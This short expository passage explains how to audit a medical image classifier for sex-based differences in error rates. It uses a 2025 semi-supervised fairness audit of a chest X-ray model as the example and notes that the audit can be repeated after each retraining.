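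Auditing any classifier's error rates requires only its predictions and a set of correct labels, which need not be large. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a chest X-ray model for differences between men and women with 500 labelled images and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Using the unlabelled images reduced the variance of the estimated difference in true positive rates by 61%, equivalent to having about 1,280 labelled images. The audit found a possible difference in true positive rates but no clear difference in false positive rates. A hospital could repeat such an audit after each refit. Because the encoder stays fixed, any change in the results on the same images must come from the new last layer or its threshold.
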